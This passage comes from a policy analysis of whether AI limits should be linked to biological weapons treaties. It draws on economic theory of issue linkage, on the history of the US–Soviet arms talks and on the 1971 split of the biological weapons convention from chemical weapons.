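If the state cheated on both agreements, it would gain 7 and lose 9, so it complies with both. For the inspections agreement alone, the loss from cheating exceeds the gain by 4, which is more than enough to cover the AI limit's shortfall of 2.

If the gain from cheating on AI rises from 5 to 8, the total gain from cheating becomes 10 against a loss of 9, and the state breaks both agreements. The inspections would have survived on their own. Impatience can have the same effect. If the AI gain stays at 5 but *δ* falls to 0.5, the future losses shrink to 2 for inspections and 1 for AI. The inspections would just hold on their own, because the gain from cheating on them is also 2, but the linked agreement collapses because the total gain of 7 far exceeds the total loss of 3. A government that believes it is in a race to build powerful AI may well be this impatient.

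Linking two issues makes agreement neither easier nor harder if the issues are alike and independent. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston proved this in 1990 for companies that fix prices in several markets, and Conconi restates the result for governments. Linking identical issues doubles both the gain from cheating and the punishment for it, so the incentive to cheat doesn't change. Linkage can help only if the issues differ or interact.

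Spagnolo (2001) takes the argument furthest in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*. In his two-country model, a single "grand international agreement" is usually best because it pools spare deterrence from every issue and applies it where countries need it. But he ignores the costs of negotiating and running a complicated agreement, and his countries can leave out an issue that would make the rest fail, which negotiators committed to an all-or-nothing deal cannot do.

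Spagnolo also asks what happens when the issues interact. Two issues are *substitutes* if success on one makes success on the other less valuable. Linkage works especially well for substitutes, because a state that cheats on both gains less than the sum of the two separate gains, and losing cooperation on both hurts it more than the sum of the two separate losses. Issues are *complements* if success on one makes success on the other more valuable. In the example above, cheating on both might then bring 10 instead of 7, which is enough to break the linked agreement.

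In an earlier version of *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo concluded that linking complementary issues reduces the deterrence available. The 2001 revision narrows that claim. A state can cheat on two complementary issues at once whether or not a treaty links them, so governments must deter the double breach either way. Linkage does harm only if it stops governments from handing the issues to separate independent agencies, such as central banks, that would not cheat together, and only if the issues have similar amounts of spare deterrence, so that pooling it would bring little benefit.

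AI and biological weapons look more like complements, because an illicit AI system could speed up an illicit weapons programme. Spagnolo's exception would still seldom apply, since few governments would put weapons policy under an agency as independent as a central bank. The greater danger is that states would accept weaker weapons controls in exchange for AI compliance. Nuno Limão found a similar effect when he modelled tariffs and cross-border pollution. According to Conconi's 2018 survey, his model showed that if the two policies are independent of each other, linking their enforcement strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other.

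The spare deterrence also has to exist, which means other states must be willing to suspend something valuable under the biological weapons agreement when a member breaks an AI limit. They could hardly threaten to start making biological weapons, and the present BWC has no inspections or similar benefits for them to withhold. Some deterrence may come from domestic politics instead. *Linkage Politics* (1994) models a government that makes promises at home and abroad, where breaking a promise in one setting can end cooperation in the other. If the government's promises are more credible in one setting, linkage lets it use that credibility in the other, though under some conditions it does better by not linking them.

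### Making one treaty the price of another

Conditionality addresses a different problem, that some states prefer to stay outside an agreement. A country that refuses to cut its emissions still enjoys the cleaner air that other countries' cuts produce, but the members of a trade agreement can shut it out of their markets. Governments can therefore try to make access to their markets conditional on environmental cooperation. Vaaßen reports calculations by the economist William Nordhaus in which even small tariffs against non-members created a large and stable climate agreement. Without a penalty, no coalition that cut emissions efficiently was stable.

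Conconi's 2001 paper shows that such a rule can also backfire. She compares conditionality with *separation*, which forbids states to punish conduct on one issue by withholding cooperation on another, and with open rules, which leave them free to do so. The analysis builds on *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni 2001), which distinguishes voluntary exchanges across issues from a compulsory tie-in. That paper finds that a tie-in can destabilize an agreement among all countries that would otherwise be stable.

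This happens because conditionality limits how the remaining members can respond when a country leaves. Suppose one of three countries stops cutting its pollution and hopes to benefit from the efforts of the other two. Under open rules, the other two can stop cutting pollution as well and keep trading with each other. The country that left then gains nothing from their efforts, so it may come back or never leave at all. Under conditionality, the other two can cooperate on trade only if they also cooperate on pollution. If trade matters enough to them, they keep both agreements going, and the country that left gets cleaner air without cutting its own pollution.

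Conditionality is more likely to help if the added issue has low stakes compared with the main agreement. It also helps if every country prefers partial cooperation on the added issue to none, because an outsider could then free-ride effectively even under open rules. It is more likely to hinder agreement if complying on the added issue is costly and outsiders would otherwise have limited scope to free-ride. One country may then find it attractive and feasible to stay out of cooperation on either issue. Conconi concludes that trade conditions may suit relatively small environmental problems, while climate change may be better handled separately.

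These conditions suggest that the direction of the link matters a great deal. An AI agreement that offered advanced chips only to members of the BWC would attach a light obligation to a valuable benefit. That is the favourable case, although the gain would be small because very few states remain outside the BWC. A protocol on biological inspections that admitted only states with AI limits would attach a demanding obligation to a benefit that many governments value much less. A state with a large AI industry could decline and lose only a place in an inspection system that it may never have wanted.

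### Many states and one veto

Most of the theory concerns two or three states, whereas the BWC has 189 parties and decides by consensus. If each state were 98% likely to accept a proposal and decided independently, two states would agree 96% of the time (0.98²), but 189 would agree only about 2% of the time (0.98¹⁸⁹).

Small changes in each state's chance of accepting then have a large effect on the chance of consensus. If an added issue raised every state's chance of accepting to 99%, the chance of consensus would rise to 15%. If it lowered every state's chance to 97%, the chance of consensus would fall to 0.3%. A package negotiated between two states has to suit only those two governments, but under a consensus rule any government unhappy enough to object can block it, and a concession that wins over one group of states is often a burden to another. If a two-thirds vote were enough, a few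 unhappy states could not block the package.

Real governments' decisions are not independent, because many follow an ally or a regional group, and a government that stands alone against 188 others comes under pressure to give way. If the 189 states voted in ten solid blocs, each 98% likely to accept, they would reach consensus about 82% of the time. Negotiators also rewrite a text when someone objects, whereas the calculation assumes only one attempt. On the other hand, a government may object to a proposal it likes in order to win concessions in return for its consent, and every added issue gives it something more to ask for.

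Larger negotiations are also harder to conduct. Tollison and Willett recognised that linkage becomes more difficult when many parties or domestic interests take part, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that Sebenius stressed the same problem. Vaaßen describes a simple version of the argument by Henrik Horn and Petros Mavroidis. If negotiators must consider four combinations of policies on trade and four on the environment, two separate negotiations involve eight combinations in total, but a joint one involves 16 (4 × 4). The experts on each subject must also learn enough about the other to judge an exchange of concessions between them. A joint negotiation on AI and biology would need specialists in computing hardware and in pathogens, and few people know both fields well.

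These costs help to explain why governments usually make separate agreements, as Maggi observed, even though most of the theory favours linkage. Governments link issues more often in regional agreements than in worldwide ones, which Conconi attributes to the smaller number of countries involved.

### Evidence from alliance and trade talks

Few researchers have tested whether linkage makes agreement more likely. The main difficulty is that archives preserve treaties much better than failed negotiations, and a study of successes alone cannot show what distinguishes them from failures. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), Poast searched diplomatic histories for military alliance talks that had failed. He combined these with an existing database of alliances to get 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, each involving at least one European power. Of these, 181 produced an alliance.

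Poast chose military alliances because states can easily negotiate them without discussing trade, so a trade offer in such talks clearly links the two issues. He matched negotiations that included a trade offer with ones that did not, using factors such as the number of states, the size of their armed forces, whether they shared borders and whether they had negotiated before. He then compared how often each group reached agreement. For 1860 to 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have failed to record some offers in talks that collapsed, and after allowing for this Poast put the effect at no more than 23 points.

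In *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (2013), Poast applied the method to the years from 1815 to 1859 and found no benefit from trade offers. They were associated with a 51-point fall in the probability of agreement, although he urged great caution because he had so few cases. An offer helps only if the other side wants what it contains, and Poast argues that European governments did not yet value free trade. In 1816, for example, Britain offered to help Spain suppress rebellions in its colonies if Spain opened them to trade, and Spain refused. By his account, free trade became an accepted tool of diplomacy only after Britain and France signed a major trade treaty in 1860.

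Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, also exam­ines whether linked agreements last. It studies buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are therefore risky allies. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded less often than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms less often. He argues that if linkage works when a state's survival is at stake, it should work almost anywhere.

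The dataset contains only 12 trade offers, spread over both periods, so the 36-point estimate depends on a handful of negotiations. Governments may also have made offers mainly when they could see that an alliance was close, and matching on army size and borders would not fully correct for that. The talks involved two to five states, so they are a poor guide to a forum of 189 states.

The offers also differ in content. In Poast's cases, a government added a benefit to a military commitment. An AI limit would benefit some states and burden others, and for the burdened states it would be more like Britain's demand on Spain than an added benefit. Poast's evidence supports adding something that reluctant states want, such as access to technology, but gives much less support to adding a second restriction.

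Evidence from trade negotiations supports the same conclusion. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999 over agriculture, which governments find especially hard to open to imports. Japan and Europe liberalised more when a formal negotiating framework tied farm products to industrial goods. Davis argues that institutions make the link credible, which gives manufacturers who want export markets a reason to press their government to overrule the farmers. Poast points out that Davis used the institutional setting as a stand-in for linkage and did not observe individual offers, so the setting may have helped in other ways.

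Combining AI limits with biological inspections could easily make domestic agreement harder. AI developers might oppose the limits while drug companies opposed the inspections, and a joint negotiation would give the two industries a reason to lobby together. Proponents would need a group with as much to gain as the exporters had in the farm talks, and a package made up only of restrictions does not obviously create one.

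## What did linkage achieve in the US–Soviet arms talks?

The United States and the Soviet Union used linkage for two decades, in two forms that people often confuse. American governments tied arms talks to Soviet political conduct, for example in Vietnam or Ethiopia. This seems to have achieved little beyond delay. Both governments also tied one category of weapon to another, above all nuclear missiles to the defences that might shoot them down. This helped to produce the first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, but it blocked a much larger agreement in 1986.

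### Vietnam first, missiles later

In July 1968 President Lyndon Johnson announced talks with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons, the long-range nuclear forces each country could use to strike the other. He postponed the talks after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia the next month. Soviet leaders wanted to begin them when Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger tried to get something in return for starting.

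On 2 January 1969, before Nixon's inauguration, Kissinger told Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington, that Nixon wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before committing himself to arms talks. The conversation appears in *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, a volume of documents in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States series. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to press its ally in Hanoi towards a settlement and to help calm the conflict between Israel and the Soviet-armed Arab states. Over Berlin, they asked mainly for quiet. Later in 1969, Kissinger also offered a reward, telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington could give the Middle East more high-level attention if Vietnam were settled, according to a record published by the National Security Archive, a research institute.

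Nixon (1969), in *Letter From President Nixon to Secretary of Defense Laird*, explained the reasoning behind linkage to his cabinet. He wrote that Soviet leaders could not expect the benefits of cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another. He said he did not want "artificial linkages" between particular details, but he did want to time the arms talks in light of the Middle East and the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, and to keep open, at least in public, the possibility that no talks would take place.

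The Soviet answer was polite and conceded little. Dobrynin told Secretary of State William Rogers that linking missile talks to other issues would be unfortunate. On 17 February he told Nixon that his government would discuss missiles and the Middle East at the same time, and advised against starting with the hardest problems. Soviet leaders offered to support the Paris talks if the Americans treated all the Vietnamese parties as equals. On Berlin, Dobrynin denied that his government had caused the tension.

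Nixon insisted on linkage in his relations with Moscow, according to the preface to that volume of Foreign Relations of the United States, but he then softened his demand. He told Dobrynin at this meeting that agreement on one issue need not wait for a settlement of the others, and two days later he assured congressional leaders that progress on one was not "a condition" of progress on another. By early May, according to another document in the series, an American diplomat was telling Dobrynin that Washington hoped to discuss a date and place before long.

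In July Nixon told American ambassadors in Bangkok that he saw no significant progress on the Middle East or in the public talks on Vietnam, where the Soviets had played a minimal role. He added that in the Soviets' place he would keep making trouble for the United States in Vietnam. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) still opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

The talks began almost ten months after Nixon's inauguration, though linkage does not explain all of the delay. A briefing paper written for the new administration in January had recommended waiting so that officials could review the subject and consult European allies. Both arsenals grew in the meantime. In April Nixon read a forecast that the Soviet Union would probably overtake the United States in intercontinental missiles by the middle of the year, and called it "very important and accurate".

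The United States was also testing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which allow one missile to deliver several warheads to different targets. It began deploying them in June 1970. A ban would have been easier to verify before the tests were complete, because satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. An earlier start to the talks still might not have produced a ban, since Nixon and Kissinger rejected one when others proposed it.

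### Kissinger's case for linkage

Kissinger gave his reasons to reporters on 6 February 1969, in a briefing that the State Department later published alongside Nixon's letter. In the 1950s, he said, governments had believed that they must settle political disputes before they could limit arms. Arms control specialists then went to the other extreme and treated the arms race as almost independent of politics. Ten years of negotiation on that basis had produced some treaties, but arms and tension had both increased. He could hardly think of a dangerous crisis in the previous twenty years that the balance of arms had caused, whereas political conflict had caused many. He feared that arms control on its own would become a "safety valve", making political conflict safer to pursue without reducing it.

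In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Kissinger distinguished two meanings of "linkage". A diplomat may deliberately use one issue as leverage on another, or the issues may be connected whether anyone wants it or not, because what a great power does in one region affects its relations everywhere else. This is close to the distinction between tactical and substantive linkage.

Events support him on the second meaning. Nobody had planned to make arms talks depend on Czechoslovakia, but Johnson could hardly have opened them that autumn. His case for leverage is weaker. The Americans wanted limits on missiles too, so refusing to talk would have hurt both sides. They also asked a lot of the Soviets in return. Nixon acknowledged to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that China made the Soviet position in Vietnam delicate, since China and the Soviet Union were rivals for Hanoi's loyalty.

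Hardt argues in *The Prophet as Statesman* that Kissinger's method of fitting every event into one framework tended to make him overlook what was distinctive about each, and that he never won lasting support for the framework at home. Dobrynin had in effect offered Nixon a practical alternative, which was to start where agreement was possible and let small steps improve the rest of the relationship.

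### Berlin, China and the Moscow summit

By 1971 Kissinger was mainly using linkage in the opposite direction, treating political issues as leverage on arms. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were negotiating over the status of Berlin, and Soviet leaders badly wanted an agreement. Kissinger's aide William Hyland, quoted in *A Key Point in Our Relationship* from Foreign Relations of the United States, recalled a plan made that January for Kissinger to settle Berlin and break the deadlock on missiles in private talks with Dobrynin, while signalling to China that the United States was ready for a significant move.

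Nixon secretly recorded many of the discussions that followed. In *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan use the recordings to show that Kissinger was ready to hold up the Berlin negotiations even if the delay brought down the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt. In late May, when Kissinger thought Soviet negotiators were retreating from an understanding on arms, he told Nixon that he had instructed the American ambassador to drag out the Berlin talks.

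The four powers signed a Berlin agreement in September 1971, and Nixon signed two arms agreements in Moscow the following May. These agreements are the best evidence that political leverage worked, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to agree. Nixon believed that economic difficulties and fear of China were pushing the civilians among them towards better relations with the West. Soviet leaders also wanted to limit American missile defences for military reasons. And they had accepted the outline of the arms bargain by 10 February, more than three months before Kissinger ordered the delay in May.

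Both governments abandoned linkage when it threatened the arms agreements, which survived as a result. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched a massive offensive with Soviet weapons, and Nixon responded by bombing the North and mining its harbours two weeks before he was due in Moscow. Kissinger writes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that these events threatened everything the private channel was supposed to build. The National Security Archive notes that Dobrynin had wrongly expected the approaching summit to restrain Nixon. The Soviet leaders received Nixon anyway, although under the rule in his 1969 letter both sides had equally good reason to call off the summit, Nixon because the Soviets had armed the offensive and the Soviets because he had attacked their ally.

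### SALT II and the Senate

The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles was to last only five years. Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, wanted to replace it quickly with a treaty, SALT II, and to keep the negotiations separate from other disputes. His officials were divided, and some hoped to use the treaty to restrain the Soviet Union in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, but Carter gave them little support, according to Oyos's history of his arms control policy.

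The dispute became public over the Horn of Africa. In 1977 and 1978 the Soviet Union sent weapons and Cuba sent troops to help Ethiopia fight Somalia over the Ogaden region. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, warned in March 1978 that such conduct would complicate the arms talks. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, publicly denied any linkage because he thought the treaty too valuable to risk. The negotiations continued, and the Cubans stayed in Ethiopia. Brzezinski later wrote that SALT lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden, meaning that a weak American response had encouraged further Soviet interventions, which destroyed support for the treaty in the United States.

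Soviet leaders tried linkage too. When Carter recognised the People's Republic of China in December 1978, they postponed the summit at which the two presidents were to sign SALT II. Oyos estimates that this caused a delay of three or four months. Carter didn't change his China policy. Each government wrongly assumed that the other valued the treaty enough to give way elsewhere. Oyos concludes that linkage brought few identifiable benefits and mainly slowed arms control.

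Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, but it still needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Any 34 senators could therefore impose the linkage that Carter had resisted. At the end of August Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, announced that a Soviet combat brigade was stationed in Cuba and insisted that the Senate would not approve the treaty while the troops remained. Soviet leaders refused to withdraw them. American officials then discovered that Soviet troops had probably been there since the early 1960s, and Carter settled for assurances and closer surveillance. The affair took up weeks that he needed for winning votes. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside.

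The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the attempt to ratify the treaty, but it might have failed anyway. Oyos thinks the outcome was already too close to call. Opponents such as Senator Henry Jackson and Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, thought the terms gave the Soviet Union too much room to improve its missiles and the United States too little ability to verify compliance. Carter was also unpopular, and after Vietnam and Watergate senators deferred less to presidents on foreign policy. Both governments still broadly observed the limits for several years, including under Carter's more hawkish successor, Ronald Reagan. Evidently they found the limits useful even when relations were very bad.

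### Joining missiles to missile defences

Missiles and missile defences affect each other directly. If one country can shoot down incoming missiles, its rival has a reason to build more so that some get through. Defences also make a surprise attack more tempting, because the attacker could destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and try to intercept the few that survived. A government deciding how many missiles it can safely give up therefore needs to know what defences its remaining missiles would face.

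The two sides disagreed over whether to limit offensive or defensive weapons first. In December 1970 Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems alone, leaving offensive weapons for later. Such a treaty would have restricted Safeguard, an American system planned for up to 12 sites, while the Soviet Union continued to build missiles. Nixon and Kissinger saw limits on Safeguard as the main concession they could trade for limits on those missiles, and they did not want to make it early. Some American officials preferred to start with defences, arguing that once both sides had strict limits on ABM systems, neither would feel pressure to add missiles to overcome them.

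On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered Dobrynin a compromise. The United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new intercontinental missile launchers while the two sides worked on a fuller agreement on offensive weapons. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would concentrate on ABM systems that year and, "together with concluding an agreement to limit ABMs", would agree on certain measures to limit offensive weapons. Each side gave ground on the weapon that worried the other more. According to bargaining theory, linkage should help in this kind of exchange.

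Kissinger told the press that the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of linking offence and defence. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, did not learn of the private talks until the day before the announcement. Garrity and Mahan cite his objection that the Soviets had insisted on this principle from the beginning and had departed from it only partly, in late 1970. The documents support Smith, since Soviet leaders had already endorsed limiting offensive and defensive weapons together in the note that Dobrynin delivered in February 1969. Kissinger had largely won back a position the Soviets had held two years earlier, when they had fewer missiles.

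The announcement was also vague. Kissinger had asked for the word "simultaneously" in the Soviet letter that accompanied the deal, but he settled for Dobrynin's assurance that the letter implied it. Within days, Soviet negotiators proposed settling the ABM agreement in full before discussing a freeze on missiles. The two sides needed nearly another year to agree on the order of business, the date of the freeze, the number of ABM sites and whether to include missiles on submarines.

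Nixon and Kissinger were not sure they wanted submarine missiles in the package. In March 1972 Kissinger told Nixon that he thought they did not, but that they could hardly go against the military chiefs. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, quotes the exchange in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012). The package grew because it had to satisfy the leaders' own institutions as well as the leaders themselves.

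Washington initially wanted to hold back two less contentious agreements, on preventing accidental war and improving the hotline between the two capitals, until the whole arms package was ready. It relented, which allowed the two governments to sign both in September 1971, eight months before the main accords.

### What the 1972 accords left free

The ABM Treaty had no end date. It allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The five-year Interim Agreement held land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union and capped submarine missiles. According to the Defense Department's official history *SALT II*, the Soviet Union received the higher numbers because American technology was better. The accords did not limit warheads, MIRVs or the modernisation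 of existing weapons.

The omission mattered because the Interim Agreement counted launchers. By the mid-1970s the United States had installed 550 Minuteman III missiles, each able to carry three warheads. Replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with these could add up to 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union soon put MIRVs on its own, larger missiles. Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* argues that Nixon and Kissinger had gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority and had misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. In his view the agreement spurred the arms race.

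The package linking missiles to missile defences left gaps in the limits, and both governments could shift their competition to whatever it did not cover. In July 1970 Kissinger predicted that limits on Soviet defences would increase the pressure on Washington to curtail MIRVs, whose main military justification was to overwhelm such defences. The United States continued its MIRV programme even after the two governments agreed to limit defences. This is also evidence against the expectation of some officials that restraint on defences would lead naturally to restraint on missiles.

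Linkage's contribution to the ABM Treaty is uncertain. Krepon calls the treaty a significant achievement, but notes that Congress would not pay for a nationwide defence and that industry could not have built one that worked. The two sides might well have agreed to limit ABM systems alone, as Soviet negotiators had proposed. Linkage more clearly helped produce the Interim Agreement, which Krepon considers deeply imperfect but a useful foundation for later treaties.

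To preserve their leverage after the signing, the Americans declared that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not reach a more complete offensive agreement within five years. The five years ended in 1977 without one. By then the threat had little force, because few in Washington wanted to revive an expensive race in missile defences to punish slow progress on offensive missiles. The United States stayed in the treaty until 2002.

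### How one package failed at Reykjavik and part of it succeeded

Missile defence returned to the centre of the talks in 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences that might include weapons in space. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met him in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986 and proposed a single package. The two countries would halve their strategic weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. They would also promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to test space-based defences only in laboratories during that time.

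Reagan and Gorbachev came very close to a deal on missiles. They agreed in outline to halve strategic forces and to keep only 100 intermediate-range warheads each, outside Europe, and they even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. Reagan wanted most of the package, but he believed that the added laboratory rule would kill SDI, which made the whole package worse for him than no deal. He refused the rule, Gorbachev would not agree to the rest without it, and they left with no agreement.

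Linking strategic missile cuts to SDI made military sense, because an American defence would have far fewer missiles to stop if the Soviet Union halved its strategic force. Intermediate-range missiles had much less to do with SDI. The Soviet ones threatened Europe and Asia, and the two sides could decide whether to scrap them without resolving the dispute over weapons in space. Gorbachev had said in Paris in October 1985 that these missiles could be settled separately, but at Reykjavik he tied them to SDI again, largely for bargaining advantage.

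On 28 February 1987, Gorbachev separated the talks on intermediate-range missiles from those on strategic weapons and missile defences. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty just over nine months later, on 8 December. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. The Soviet Union kept strategic cuts tied to an agreement on missile defences until September 1989, and the two sides did not sign the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty until July 1991.

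Other factors besides separation helped bring about the INF Treaty. Since 1983 the United States had been stationing missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and Soviet leaders very much wanted them removed. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and some Soviet scientists doubted that SDI would ever work. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, argued publicly in February 1987 for dropping the package. Reagan needed a success after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Gorbachev also made further concessions during 1987, including agreeing to eliminate all the missiles he had earlier wanted to keep in Asia.

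The failed package may even have helped by drawing out offers that both sides could use later. At Reykjavik, for example, Gorbachev no longer insisted that British and French missiles count in the balance. But the two leaders had largely agreed on intermediate-range missiles in October and could not sign because of SDI. Most of the other pressures on them already existed then, so the tie to SDI is the most plausible explanation for the delay.

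### From two governments to 189

These cases involve only two governments and a handful of outcomes, each with several possible causes. They show some ways linkage can help or hinder talks, but not how often it does either. They are a better guide to direct talks between the United States and China on AI than to negotiations within the BWC, which has 189 parties.

The clearest difference between the US–Soviet talks and the BWC is in how linked issues can be separated. Gorbachev could let the INF Treaty go ahead with one announcement because he was the one holding it back. Under the BWC's consensus rule, removing an issue would need the consent of every government that hoped to gain from it, so if one member agreed to separate AI limits from biological inspections, another could still insist on keeping them together.

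Each superpower also possessed the weapons that the other wanted to limit. Most BWC members have no frontier AI systems, so they would have to bargain with something other than restraint in building them. They also could not easily imitate Kissinger's methods. He and Dobrynin bargained in secret and kept even the American secretary of state uninformed, yet they still left a phrase so unclear that their negotiators argued over it for months. Larger conferences also use private meetings, but the results have to satisfy delegations that did not attend them.

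The American ratification rule, however, is the same whether a treaty has two members or 189. If a protocol to the BWC also limited frontier AI, 34 senators could defeat it, and opponents of the AI limits could join opponents of biological inspections to reach that number.

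## What happened when biological weapons were split from chemical weapons?

Governments spent years trying to ban biological and chemical weapons together, then banned them separately. That split is the closest historical test of whether to attach AI limits to the weapons treaties or negotiate them on their own. After the Soviet Union agreed to the split in March 1971, negotiators finished the biological treaty in six months, but it still has no inspectors. The chemical treaty took another 21 years.

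### Why the joint talks stalled

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons, so states could still make and keep them. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan for general disarmament that would ban production, but only in its second stage. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's history, *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), records no progress on those plans. Negotiators turned to smaller agreements, and in 1968 the disarmament committee in Geneva took up chemical and biological weapons as a separate subject. The two superpowers chaired the committee jointly. By 1971 it had 25 active members, including 12 non-aligned states, which belonged to neither bloc.

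Most of the difficulty came from chemical weapons. Several armies held them and thought they might need them, if only to deter an enemy from using them first. The United States argued that such countries would want reliable assurance that others were disarming too, according to the State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. That assurance would require checking the chemical industry. American negotiators calculated that 1% of annual US phosphorus production could yield 10,000 tons of nerve agent, enough for 3 million artillery shells. They wanted on-site inspections but admitted they could not yet define what would be enough. Soviet negotiators refused to let foreigners into their factories and said a real system would need a controller in every pharmacy and garage.

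The Vietnam War made the definition of a chemical weapon contentious. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides there, and the US government denied that the Geneva Protocol covered either. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that the Protocol covered both, with only the United States, Australia and Portugal voting against, as Wright notes in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (1990).

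### Britain's smaller treaty

On 6 August 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons before chemical ones. In its working paper, which SIPRI reprints, the British delegation accepted that verification in the usual sense was impossible for both kinds of weapon. Doctors and vets need the same organisms that an army would use, and a makeshift laboratory could grow them quickly and cheaply.

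Britain argued that governments might give up biological weapons largely on trust, without verification, but would not do the same with chemical weapons. Its reasons were that no one had established that any state had used biological weapons, and that people found them even more abhorrent than gas. The delegation wrote that the alternative was "doing nothing at all".

Britain's plan was stricter in some ways than the treaty governments eventually signed. States would renounce the use of biological weapons in all circumstances, stop making them and end research aimed at making them. They would open suspicious research to civilian health authorities, and a UN body of experts could investigate complaints. Britain submitted a full draft in July 1969, with a promise of further talks on chemical weapons. Lord Shepherd, a Foreign Office minister, pointed to that promise when another peer asked whether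 the two subjects still had to be handled separately, according to Hansard (1969), the record of Parliament.

### Nixon's renunciation

Britain had little support at first. When Nixon endorsed the principles of its draft on 25 November 1969, he noted that only Canada had done so before. In the same announcement he gave up biological weapons unconditionally, but he renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, so the United States could keep them for retaliation. Three months later he gave up toxins as well.

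Wright finds Nixon's precise reasons for renouncing biological weapons obscure, but she points to public protest, the weapons' doubtful military value and a fear that cheap weapons of mass destruction would strengthen small countries relative to large ones. Officials had also begun to think of the chemical and biological programmes separately. During the policy review, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped the two together, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

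The decision left the United States with little to lose from a biological treaty. American negotiators explained in Geneva that germs were useless as a deterrent, because their effects took days to appear and no rational government would answer a biological attack in kind. They argued that the United States would not need biological weapons even if another state was known to have kept them, so it did not need inspections either. They took the opposite view of chemical weapons, which worked quickly on a battlefield and could give a decisive advantage if only one side had them. This candour made other governments suspicious, and some concluded that Washington wanted separate treaties because it did not intend to give up chemical weapons.

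### The case for keeping them together

In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a single treaty covering biological and chemical weapons. They and many non-aligned governments pointed out that the Geneva Protocol treated the two together, that the same military services often handled both and that science was blurring the line between them. Their more serious objection to a separate biological treaty was that if states banned only the weapons they had little use for, they might seem to approve of chemical weapons. A Soviet delegate warned of a more intense chemical arms race, and France feared that governments would postpone a chemical ban indefinitely. Critics could also point to the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests, whose parties had exempted underground tests while declaring that they would seek to end those too, and were still testing underground in 1970.

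Some governments looked for a compromise. Sweden concluded that one treaty could ban the development and testing of both biological and chemical weapons, but that chemicals with civilian uses would need separate production rules. In July 1970 Morocco suggested a single treaty in which the biological ban would take effect at once and the chemical ban would follow when governments had agreed how to verify it.

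The following month the 12 non-aligned members jointly declared that governments should deal with both kinds of weapon together "in taking steps" towards a ban. The wording was too vague to commit anyone. Soviet negotiators read it as support for a single treaty, and American negotiators read it as permission for a series of treaties. Argentina, which had helped to write it, said that it supported neither view.

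The Soviet draft was also less ambitious than it looked. Each government would police itself. The sponsors later added a complaints procedure but never accepted routine inspection. The treaty could take effect only after all five permanent members of the Security Council ratified it, including China and France, which were not taking part in the talks. SIPRI infers that the sponsors were unwilling to give up their chemical weapons until every other major power did.

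### The Soviet reversal

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft treaty that covered only biological weapons and toxins and was very close to the British text they had been criticising. They explained that they wanted to break the deadlock, as Western governments would not renounce chemical weapons. They also adopted arguments they had previously rejected, such as the claim that a separate treaty would strengthen the Geneva Protocol.

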